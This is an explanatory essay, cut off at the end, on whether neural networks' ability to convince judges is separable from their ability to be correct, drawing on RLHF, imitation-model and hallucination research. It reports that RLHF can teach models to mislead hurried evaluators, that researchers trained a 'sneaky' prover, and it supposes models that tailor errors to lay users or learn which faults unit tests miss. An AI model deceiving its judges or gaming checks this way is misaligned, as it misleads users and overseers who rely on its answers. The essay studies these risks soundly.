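# Whether convincing and correct outputs draw on separable capabilities in neural networks

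## What "convincing", "correct" and "separable" mean

Language models are neural networks that produce text, such as answers to questions, programs and explanations of their reasoning. People mostly judge this text by reading it, and they sometimes accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The ability to produce answers that people accept may therefore not be the same as the ability to produce correct ones. Researchers disagree about how separate these abilities are. Some hold that no system could keep sounding expert without an internal model of the subject. Others treat style and knowledge as distinct skills, and some philosophers describe language models as indifferent to truth.

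Two answers to the same question show the difference. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open language models on ChatGPT's outputs, then asked ChatGPT and their best imitation how actor-critic improves over REINFORCE. Both are algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. REINFORCE uses the rewards from a trial directly to adjust the program's rule for choosing actions, which makes the adjustments noisy. Actor-critic methods add a component called the critic, which steadies the learning by estimating how good a situation is.

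ChatGPT's answer contained that point. The imitation's answer had the same layout (an opening paragraph, a list of differences, a closing summary) and the same confident tone, but it included the false claim that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues marked both texts sentence by sentence and judged ChatGPT's mostly correct and the imitation's completely inaccurate. That judgment is a little harsh because the imitation's opening sentence is fine, but every item on its list is wrong.

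### Convincing to whom, correct by what standard

A convincing output is one that a given judge, with given time and expertise, accepts as correct. Anyone who has taken a course in reinforcement learning would catch the invented critics at once, but a crowd worker paid by the task might not. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fixed all three in advance. They showed 35 freelancers a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. Each evaluator stated a confidence between 0% and 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

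The judge can also be a language model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used one to judge another model's solutions to school mathematics problems. They call its output, a number between 0 and 1, the "convincingness score". Gudibande's team used a looser measure and asked crowd workers which of two answers they preferred. A rater can prefer one answer but believe neither, so a preference is only rough evidence of acceptance.

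An output is correct if it meets a standard independent of the judge. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every unit test (an automatic check that runs the program on a set input and compares the result), with an average of 34 tests per problem. For the reading questions, they relied on three to five people who worked without a time limit, so the standard was independent of the judge under study but not of people in general. A faulty program can still pass all its tests, and the grader in Kirchner's experiment compared only final answers, so it counted a solution as correct even if a wrong step happened to lead to the right answer.

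Some outputs have no standard of correctness. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Approval is the only measure of which poem is better, so it can't be compared with correctness.

Where both measures exist, they give four cells. The examples assume a lay reader with a few minutes to spare.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
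|---|---|---|
| Convincing | ChatGPT's answer on actor-critic methods | The imitation model's answer to the same question |
| Not convincing | Solutions from a model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only to reach the right result, which people found hard to check in limited time | A program that crashes on its first run |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts: the upper right cell divided by the whole right-hand column.

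Kirchner and colleagues also state what it would take for the two properties to coincide. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* to problem *x* is correct and 0 if not, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the judge's score. They ask for two things of a model π and its judge:

- Completeness: for every problem *x*, *c*(*x*, π(*x*)) = *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every model π′ of the same family and every *x*, if *c*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0 then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

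Under completeness, everything the model writes is both convincing and correct. If the judge is sound, the model cannot be convincing and wrong, whatever goes on inside it and even if its training rewards such outputs. Kirchner's team trained a model with that reward, called a "sneaky" prover, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) still includes that role in its baseline. Whether the two properties separate in a model's outputs therefore depends on both the model and the judge.

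### Plausible, fluent and confident

Research on hallucination (false statements by language models) has often combined these two axes into a single error rate. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

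They propose treating incorrectness and plausibility as separate dimensions. To assess incorrectness, they repeat a question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they label the error a "semantic illusion". If none does, and no response expresses doubt, they label it a "confabulation". They assess plausibility by confidence, meaning the absence of any stated doubt. They argue that fluency "draws no useful boundary" because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent.

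Kim and colleagues tested two mid-sized models on trivia questions. Of the questions the models got wrong, 36% counted as confabulations, 62% as semantic illusions and 2% as admissions of doubt. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, admissions of doubt rose to 32%, and semantic illusions stayed about the same at 64%. For nearly a third of these questions, then, the models could be brought to express doubt on at least one version of the question, but they answered no version correctly.

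However, this definition doesn't measure whether a reader is convinced. An expert may dismiss an unhedged answer, and a hedged one such as "I think it was 1988" may persuade. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) uses a different measure, which counts a wrong answer as plausible if it is the right kind of thing, such as a university when the correct answer is a university. By that measure, 80.9% of 13,960 hallucinated answers were plausible. Both measures are easier to collect than human judgments, but both can differ from them.

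### How developers train models and researchers look inside them

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to state governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

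Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Gudibande's imitation models were fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect human judgments of its outputs, train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs receive high scores from the reward model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which people see two answers to a prompt *x* and choose one. Training assumes that the probability of that choice is σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)), where *r* is the reward model's score and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and it adjusts the reward model to make the observed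 choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for correctness, which affects the reward only as far as the people choosing noticed it, and Lambert accordingly calls the reward "at best a proxy objective".

A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists unit tests for code and exact matches with a known answer in mathematics. Such checks take few resources to run and give the same score every time, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that they work only for tasks a program can check, which mostly excludes open-ended helpfulness.

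Researchers study the inside of a network through its activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it.

Steering tests whether a network uses a particular direction in its activations, such as one that separates true from false statements. The researcher adds that direction to the activations and observes how the output changes. In ablation, the researcher sets some neurons or directions to zero and measures which abilities get worse.

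### Three senses of separable

Convincingness and correctness are separable in behaviour if their scores vary independently across outputs or models, so that outputs can be convincing and correct, convincing and incorrect, unconvincing and correct, or unconvincing and incorrect. They are separable in training if some training procedure raises one without the other. They are separable in representation if different parts of the network encode them.

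The usual standard for separability in representation is double dissociation, which comes from neuroscience. Damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. In a neural network, the parts can be subspaces of the activations as well as groups of neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) tested small recurrent networks that perform several cognitive tasks. For one pair of unrelated tasks in one type of network, ablating the neurons that seemed specialised for each task gave no double dissociation, a score of 0.00 on the paper's index. Rotating the activation space first and ablating whole subspaces raised the index to 0.37, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 0.47, so two functions can share nearly all their neurons and still be separable. The paper also reports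 a split between syntax and semantics in language models, but the evidence there is weaker because it tested whether each subspace retrieved the right kind of similar sentence, not whether damage impaired a working ability.

Separability in behaviour does not guarantee separability in training, which in turn does not guarantee separability in representation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage behind them. Suppose this generator can still produce every combination of red or black hair with green or brown leaves. Hair and foliage are then separable in behaviour. But fine-tuning the generator only on redder hair would change the leaves too, because the update would alter neurons that affect both. If a penalty were added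 for any change in the leaves, training might find a coordinated adjustment of many weights that reddens the hair and keeps the foliage the same, without giving either its own neurons or its own subspace. Hair and foliage would then be separable in training but not in representation. Separability in training also depends on the training signal, much as convincingness depends on the judge.

Kumar and colleagues support the general point with two real networks that draw the same picture of a skull, so their outputs alone don't show how they differ internally. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by picking the ones they liked, and the other from conventional training. Changing a single well-chosen weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, whereas changes to the conventional network tend to produce incoherent distortions.

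Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, then repeatedly fine-tuned networks of both kinds on part of their input. The well-organised networks preserved far more of their behaviour on the rest of the input, as long as the new pattern suited their organisation and the step was not too large. Internal structure therefore affects, but does not fully determine, what training can change in isolation. These are toy networks that each compute one image or one simple curve, so the result can't be assumed to apply to language models.

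### Why the answer matters

Developers want correct outputs, but for many language model tasks they can measure only whether people approve. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: the correctness developers care about, the verdict of a person with limited time, and the reward model's prediction of that verdict, which is what RLHF actually raises. People in a hurry miss subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and a reward model trained on their verdicts picks up the same weaknesses.

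If convincing and correct output draw on one capability, this problem shrinks as models improve. Better models would win approval mainly by being right more often, so human approval would become a better guide to correctness. If they draw on two, a model could get better at winning approval while its accuracy stayed the same, and the false positive rate would rise. A developer can't tell which is happening from the approval rate alone, because it adds together the two upper cells of the table.

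## The case that sounding expert consistently requires a model of the world

Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue on rhetoric from the fourth century BC, contains an early argument that convincing speech and correct speech draw on the same capability. Phaedrus has heard that an orator needs to know only what the audience will believe, not what is true. Socrates answers that a deceiver moves listeners from one position to its opposite by small steps, because they would notice a large one (around 262 in the standard page numbering). Choosing those steps requires knowing exactly how things resemble each other and how they differ, and therefore knowing what each thing really is, so a skilled deceiver needs the same knowledge as an honest expert.

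Two pages earlier, Socrates describes a sale that needs no such knowledge. He wants to persuade Phaedrus to buy a horse for battle. Neither man knows what a horse is, but Socrates knows that Phaedrus thinks it is the tame animal with the longest ears, so a speech praising the donkey will work. The idea is ridiculous, as both men agree, because it would mean riding a donkey into battle, and a buyer who knew horses would have refused at once.

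The convergence view, the modern form of Socrates' argument, holds that no system can keep sounding expert without a world model, meaning an internal representation of what some part of the world is like and how it works, which the network uses to produce its outputs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term loosely, for predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, counts language models as a degenerate special case of world models, which would make the convergence view true by definition. The version worth testing is more specific. For example, it holds that a network must represent how reinforcement learning algorithms work to keep sounding expert about reinforcement learning.

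### Predicting what an expert writes next

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the prediction argument in March 2023. In a conversation with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that a network learning to predict the next word across many kinds of text is learning a world model, because text is "a projection of the world". In his argument, a network that compresses the correlations between words very well ends up representing whatever produced them. The same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether predicting human text could ever do more than match human performance. Sutskever thought it could, and in the part of his answer that the blog New Savanna reprints, he said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

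His example, which also appears in the web note *predicting the next word leads to real understanding*, is a detective novel. On the last page the detective names the criminal, and the network has to predict that name. Following the clues helps with this much more than knowing word frequencies does. Understanding the subject would similarly help with the question about actor-critic methods that Gudibande's imitation model got wrong. An expert's answer depends on how the algorithms work, so a network that predicted experts well would give a low probability to the false claim that REINFORCE has a critic for each action.

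Predicting text can be harder than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" could start from 89 and 97 and multiply. A network that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. Similarly, the network has to predict the results section of a scientific paper without having seen the results, as the paper's writers had. Yudkowsky also points out that predicting which mistakes someone will make is a different skill from being prone to them. The training task therefore continues to reward improvement beyond human-level ability.

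Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that a network trained to predict the next token can do more than handle word statistics. He thinks sceptics who deny this confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does afterwards. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but nobody does arithmetic by thinking about reproduction. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains also learn by constantly predicting their next sensory input, and this is how they acquire knowledge, such as that tigers pounce. Alexander thinks next-token prediction produces the same sort of knowledge. He cites research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will end. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a helical curve in a six-dimensional space and compares it with the expected line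 length by effectively rotating the curve, which is very different from using a table of which tokens tend to come before a line break.

The analogy with brains shows that prediction can build a world model. Experiments on learned world models are needed to tell whether it has done so in a particular network, and for which subjects. Yudkowsky's argument has the same limit, because it concerns the training task and not what a network learns from it. Readers raised this objection in the reviews below his essay, and one added that the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to factor large numbers, even though the training task rewards it. In an interview with Patel (2025), *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

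Training can also give a network very little reward for working out the right answer. In pretraining, the loss on each token is −log₂ of the probability that the network gave it, and training reduces the average over all tokens. Suppose a novel has five suspects. A network that gives each an equal probability has a loss of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits on the criminal's name, while one that has identified the criminal has almost none. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the difference is about 0.00002 bits per token, whereas matching the author's style reduces the loss on every page. This somewhat understates the benefit of identifying the criminal, because a network that can follow clues will also predict many other sentences better. Still, even *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), which argues that language models train on the wrong objective, accepts that they may do well on many tasks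 without explicit world modelling.

Much of the text in pretraining comes from people who are confident and wrong. A perfect predictor would continue their sentences with more confident errors. So even if prediction gives a network an expert's knowledge, the network's answers may not express it.

### Questions that nobody can prepare for

Another argument for the convergence view concerns how a speaker could keep sounding expert under questioning, and unlike the prediction argument, it doesn't depend on how a network learns. A speaker can memorise the answers to a fixed list of questions, but a judge who chooses freely can always ask one that isn't on the list.

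In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to whatever a person might type next in any possible conversation of up to an hour. The machine only looks up replies, yet it would pass any one-hour Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Block concluded that behaviour alone can't establish that a system is intelligent. If he is right, it can't establish that the system has a world model either.

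Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that a machine that looks up its replies in a table is logically possible but argues that it could not physically exist. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 questions to choose from at each turn. Every reply has to fit what came before, so the table needs an entry for each sequence of questions. For 20 turns, that is 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ entries, about a thousand times the number of atoms in the Sun. This is still well below the 10⁹⁰ to 10¹²⁰ bits that the universe could hold, according to the physicists Shieber cites. For 40 turns, the table needs 10¹²⁰ entries, and since each reply takes many bits, it would not fit in the universe.

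Memorized answers run out sooner when the judge can type anything. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible conversations roughly doubles with each character. Shieber's first, deliberately generous estimate of the universe's storage capacity is 10²⁰⁰ bits. The number of possible conversations exceeds that after about 670 characters, which is less than a minute of talk. If the capacity were a thousand orders of magnitude larger, about 800 words would be enough to exceed it.

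A machine with a smaller table might still pass by luck, since no judge asks every question. Shieber therefore treats the test as a sample. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible sequences of questions, and the judge draws *k* of them at random, the probability that it does well on more than three-quarters of the sample is below e^(−*k*/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A judge who chooses each conversation based on earlier ones may need far fewer.

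Shieber's calculation rules out memorisation, but it doesn't rule out everything else that falls short of a world model, and he claims only to have defeated Block's argument. "Sensible" here means what a person might say, and a person who has never studied reinforcement learning can talk about it sensibly and still get it wrong. To test for expertise, the judge has to check whether each answer is right, and the calculation assumes that she makes no mistakes.

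Sometimes a judge can check a claim that she could not have worked out herself. Shieber borrows the interactive proof from computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Suppose the prover claims that no relabelling of the points in one large graph (a set of points joined by lines) turns it into another. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, relabels its points at random, and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs really differ in structure, the prover can always tell. If they don't, the relabelled graph matches both and he has to guess, so his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The method depends on the verifier asking a question whose answer she privately knows, and it is hard to see what that question would be for a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion.

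An interactive proof also convinces only the person asking the questions. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can't know whether the judge asked freely or kept to topics the machine's makers had prepared. The raters in RLHF are closer to this reader than to Shieber's judge, because they usually can't ask follow-up questions.

### What an agent that reaches many goals must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that derives a world model without any interrogation. They consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The paper defines a world model as an approximation to these probabilities, which are the rules of the environment.

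The agent receives goals, such as "reach the storeroom, then press the switch". A goal may offer alternatives, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to some depth *n* greater than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch what it does can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

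|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of tries and an agent has δ = 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate of the door's probability of opening is off by at most about 0.07. At depth 10,001, the error is at most about 0.007.

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. The agent must try the door many times, and it can aim for the door to open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. Its first move shows which it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome, so when the experimenter repeats the bet with different values of *k*, the value at which the agent switches shows how often the door opens. For 100 tries, that value will be near 70.

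The result rests on strong assumptions: the agent sees the whole state of its environment, always acts the same way in the same situation, and can get from every state to every other, and the environment's rules do not change over time. Language models usually pick their tokens with some randomness and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both conditions, though for random agents it requires δ to be below one half. Success at every goal is also a strong assumption. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and five actions, a simplified version of the method still recovered the rules with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely on some goals at every depth.

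The theorem shows that an outsider can reconstruct the rules from the agent's choices but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, not that the agent consults a model of them when it chooses. It therefore proves less than the convergence view claims. The model may also be hard to find. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current language-model agents as implicit and fragmented, spread across the prompts, weights, tools and controlling code.

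A companion theorem shows that an agent whose goals all concern the next step can be optimal even if its choices carry no information about the rules. A language model that writes one answer and is rated once looks much like this agent, at least if the whole answer counts as a single action. The guarantee of a world model applies to long tasks with many stages, and most answer rating doesn't involve such tasks.

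If the goal is to satisfy a judge, the judge is part of the environment to be modeled. The states include what the judge has read and come to believe, the actions are answers, and the probabilities describe how the judge will react. An agent that met the theorem's conditions would contain a model of those reactions, something close to what alignment researchers call a human simulator. That model would include facts about reinforcement learning only to the extent that they affected the judge, just as Socrates needed to know Phaedrus's idea of a horse, not anything about real horses. One of the theorem's assumptions also fits badly here, because a judge who permanently gives up on a speaker after one bad error has entered a state from which the speaker can't get back.

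### How long a wrong speaker lasts

How much of the subject a speaker has to know depends, then, on how many errors the judge catches. Suppose a speaker is wrong on a share *e* of questions, the judge catches each error with probability *d*, and a single caught error ends the speaker's credibility. The probability of surviving *n* questions is

(1 − *ed*)ⁿ

For 20 questions this gives:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Judge catches 90% of errors | Judge catches 50% | Judge catches 5% |
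|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 4% | 74% |
| 10% | 15% | 36% | 90% |
| 1% | 83% | 90% | 99% |

A speaker who is wrong 30% of the time has almost no chance of getting past the sharpest of these judges, but gets past the laxest about three times in four. Asking more questions lowers the speaker's chance, which halves roughly every two questions with the sharp judge but only every 46 with the lax one. The speaker also has much less reason to study for the lax judge. Cutting errors from 30% to 1% raises the chance of getting past the sharp judge from 0.2% to 83%, but raises it only from 74% to 99% with the lax one.

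None of these values of *d* is a measurement, but they show that the cross-examination argument works only with a judge somewhere towards the left of the table, and that the argument itself does not establish that there is one.

The formula also overstates the support for the convergence view, because it treats every error as equally easy to catch. If a judge catches 90% of errors on half of the questions and none on the other half, a speaker who is wrong on 30% of both halves gets through 20 questions without being caught about 5% of the time. A speaker who is always right where the judge can check and wrong on 60% of the rest has the same overall error rate of 30%, but is never caught. To do this, the speaker has to know half of the subject properly and know which half the judge can check.

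### Many judges, and opponents who adapt

Defenders of the convergence view can reasonably reply that a widely used language model faces many judges. It answers nurses, tax lawyers, programmers and schoolchildren, and some of them know the subject better than any hired rater. If one of them missed an error, another would catch it. If 45 people each have an independent 5% chance of noticing an error, the probability that at least one of them notices is 90%. A model can't limit itself to errors that all these people would miss, so the simplest way to satisfy everyone is to answer correctly.

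This works only if the judges have different blind spots. If an error is so plausible that everyone overlooks it, 45 judges are no better than one. The judges also need something like a veto. RLHF doesn't give them one, because it trains a single reward model on all the raters' choices. If 5% of raters notice an error, the answer loses only about 5% of its votes, and it could easily win those back by being longer or more confident.

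The reply also depends on the model being unable to tell its judges apart, but people often reveal how much they know by how they phrase a question. A model that detected this could answer a cardiologist carefully and still give a patient convincing errors. It would need an accurate model of the heart, since otherwise the cardiologist would notice its mistakes. Convincingness and correctness would then be separable in the model's behaviour even though both drew on the same knowledge. Plato's deceiver likewise knows the truth and says something else. So even if the convergence view is right about what sounding expert requires, it may give a lay reader little assurance that a particular answer is correct.

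Ankit Maloo (2026), in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, argues that experts and language models differ in what happens after they answer. Experts' work has to survive opponents who adapt to it, whereas a rater sees one answer in isolation. For example, the other side's lawyers may read a contract years later, with money at stake, and look for the clause that fails. If the drafter tends to be careless about termination dates, the lawyers will learn to start there. A rater who compares two drafts for a few minutes mostly learns which one reads more like a contract. In the formula, an adaptive opponent raises *d* for the errors the speaker makes most often, so there is no part of the subject where the speaker can safely be wrong.

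Maloo thus accepts that real expertise requires a world model but denies that language models have acquired one. In his subtitle, he proposes moving from predicting the next token to predicting the next state. His argument seems right about raters, but models can also be trained on verifiable rewards, which give no credit for a confident tone. A fixed set of unit tests doesn't adapt either, though, so a model that trains against it for long enough may learn which faults the tests don't detect.

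## The case that style and knowledge are distinct skills

Plato also wrote the oldest well-known case for the opposite view, that style and knowledge are distinct skills. In the *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), the rhetoric teacher Gorgias recalls visiting patients with his brother and other doctors. When a patient refused medicine or surgery and the doctor could not persuade him, Gorgias did, "by no other art than that of rhetoric". He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it.

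In Plato's *Gorgias* (459, Perseus text), Socrates gets Gorgias to add the condition that an orator is more persuasive than a doctor only to people who know no medicine. Gorgias accepts this cheerfully. He thinks it very convenient to be a match for every profession after learning a single art.

His two examples differ in a way he doesn't mention. At the bedside, a doctor has already chosen the correct treatment, and a second person persuades the patient to accept it. Before the assembly, the orator has no doctor's judgment to rely on. Together, the stories describe a double dissociation, since the doctor has knowledge but can't persuade, and the orator is the reverse. Both stories, however, are boasts by a man who sells rhetoric lessons.

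### An actor lectures on game theory

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly gave an actor the name Dr. Fox and an impressive false biography, and sent him to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. Armstrong (1980) describes the lecture as double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The actor gave it three times, to a total of 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They found it clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

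Each lecture lasted an hour, with half an hour for discussion. According to the magazine *Significance*, the audience asked many questions and was satisfied with the actor's replies. The questions did not expose him, presumably because his listeners knew too little game theory to check his answers.

The study is weaker than its fame suggests, though. One commenter in the forum thread *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* read the original paper and listed the questions the audience had answered, including whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, whether he used enough examples and whether he stimulated their thinking. Someone who had understood nothing could honestly say yes to all of these. A few written comments, such as "Too intellectual a presentation", do hint that some listeners had trouble, but the researchers never asked anyone whether they had followed the talk.

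Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to new groups of students and also asked whether they had learned anything. Every group again rated the lecture highly, but the students did not believe they had learned. The lecture therefore shows that an audience will approve of a speaker with no knowledge. It is weaker evidence that they will accept what he tells them, which is what "convincing" means here.

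Ware and Williams (1974) later varied content and delivery separately in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*. They filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures made 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, and he gave each version once with enthusiasm and humour and once without. Each of the 207 students watched one lecture, rated it, and took a test of 26 multiple-choice questions.

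| Delivery | Measure | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | Average rating | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Lively | Average test score | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | Average rating | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Flat | Average test score | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

Students who saw the flat lectures rated the fullest one clearly higher than the one with 14 points. With the lively delivery, the differences in rating were not statistically significant, although students who saw the emptier lectures scored lower on the test. Good delivery therefore raised the ratings and also made them a worse guide to content. Knight, in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, reports that Williams and Ware found the same insensitivity to content in 1976, in an experiment that also varied whether students knew about the test before the lecture.

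But the lively delivery also raised test scores, by one to three points, and explained more of the variation in scores than the content did. Ware and Williams could not tell whether those students had learned more or had just tried harder on the test. Either way, the good delivery that students reward is associated with better results, at least when there is some content to deliver.

Dr. Fox only had to satisfy outsiders, but the sociologist Harry Collins, who spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, describes speakers who can satisfy insiders. They learn to discuss a field as its members do through long conversation with specialists, but they can't run its experiments or do its calculations. Collins calls this interactional expertise and distinguishes it from the contributory expertise of people who do the work.

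Collins regards interactional expertise as real knowledge, although it looks like another case of style without substance. Someone who has it can follow a technical argument and see why specialists would reject a bad one. That partly supports the convergence view, since a speaker who wants to convince insiders has to learn much of what they know. The speaker doesn't need practical skill, and a language model that only answers questions may not need it to answer them correctly.

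### Knowing a language and knowing what to say in it

Cognitive scientists draw the line between style and knowledge elsewhere. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) define formal linguistic competence as knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. English speakers use it to choose "are" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the nearest noun is singular, and to recognize that "a days" is wrong while "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It depends on abilities not specific to language, such as reasoning, knowing facts and understanding what other people think.

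The evidence for the distinction comes from studies of human brains. A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or work out what a computer program does. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, but some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

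Mahowald and colleagues conclude that good language is not evidence of good thinking, nor is bad thinking evidence of bad language. They illustrate the first point with continuations of "The meaning of life is". GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrote grammatical sentences, but one about "everything about being with people" is hard to interpret. In their account, predicting the next word is enough to master formal competence, whereas functional competence improves less reliably with scale and often needs further training or outside tools. They were describing the models of 2023 and early 2024, but their argument depends more on the distinction between formal and functional competence than on how well those models performed.

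The brain evidence also has a gap. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that a split between language and thought in patients does not show that the two develop separately in everyone else. The paper also treats such splits as proof that the two are normally integrated, which seems too strong, since a man who plays chess after losing his language shows that playing chess does not require language at that moment. But the point about development matters for neural networks, because the same training can build two abilities together even if later damage separates them. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether such a separation exists inside language models, and researchers have also tried ablating the units that respond selectively to language.

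A bigger difficulty is that formal and functional competence don't correspond to convincing and correct. The false answer about REINFORCE and its critics is grammatical, so its faults are all functional. Persuasion is functional too, since Mahowald's team lists cajoling, prevaricating and flattering among the uses of functional competence. Their distinction shows that fluency can exist without knowledge, but sounding like an expert also takes the right vocabulary, layout and degree of confidence. Whether a model can learn those without the expert's knowledge is a separate question.

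### Copying ChatGPT's manner

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the copies nearly matched the original. The makers of one, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues set out to check such claims and, in doing so, also tested whether style and knowledge are distinct skills.

They started from three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They fine-tuned these on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations people had posted online. The conversations covered a wide range of tasks, including general questions, writing, brainstorming and code.

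About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. The team had removed prompts about code because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. When the team used GPT-4 as the judge, its ratings showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more than the workers' ratings did.

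The benchmark results were different. The team tested academic knowledge with MMLU's multiple-choice questions, factual knowledge with Natural Questions, and programming with HumanEval. No matter how much of the broad set of conversations the team trained on, none of these scores improved, and some fell.

The copies' style changed quickly. Before the training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. This rose to 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. When ChatGPT was asked the same question again, it used a list again in 83% of cases, so the copy had almost matched ChatGPT's consistency with itself. GPT-4 judged 57% of answers to have an authoritative tone before the training and 99% after the first 20 million tokens. The workers' ratings also levelled off early as the team added data.

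The procedure made the answers more acceptable to crowd workers but left their accuracy unchanged or reduced it, which is very direct evidence that the two are separable in training. However, two other results from the same paper make it harder to conclude that style and knowledge are distinct skills.

The first comes from narrower imitation. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions and trained the LLaMA models only on those. This time accuracy rose. ChatGPT scored 31.

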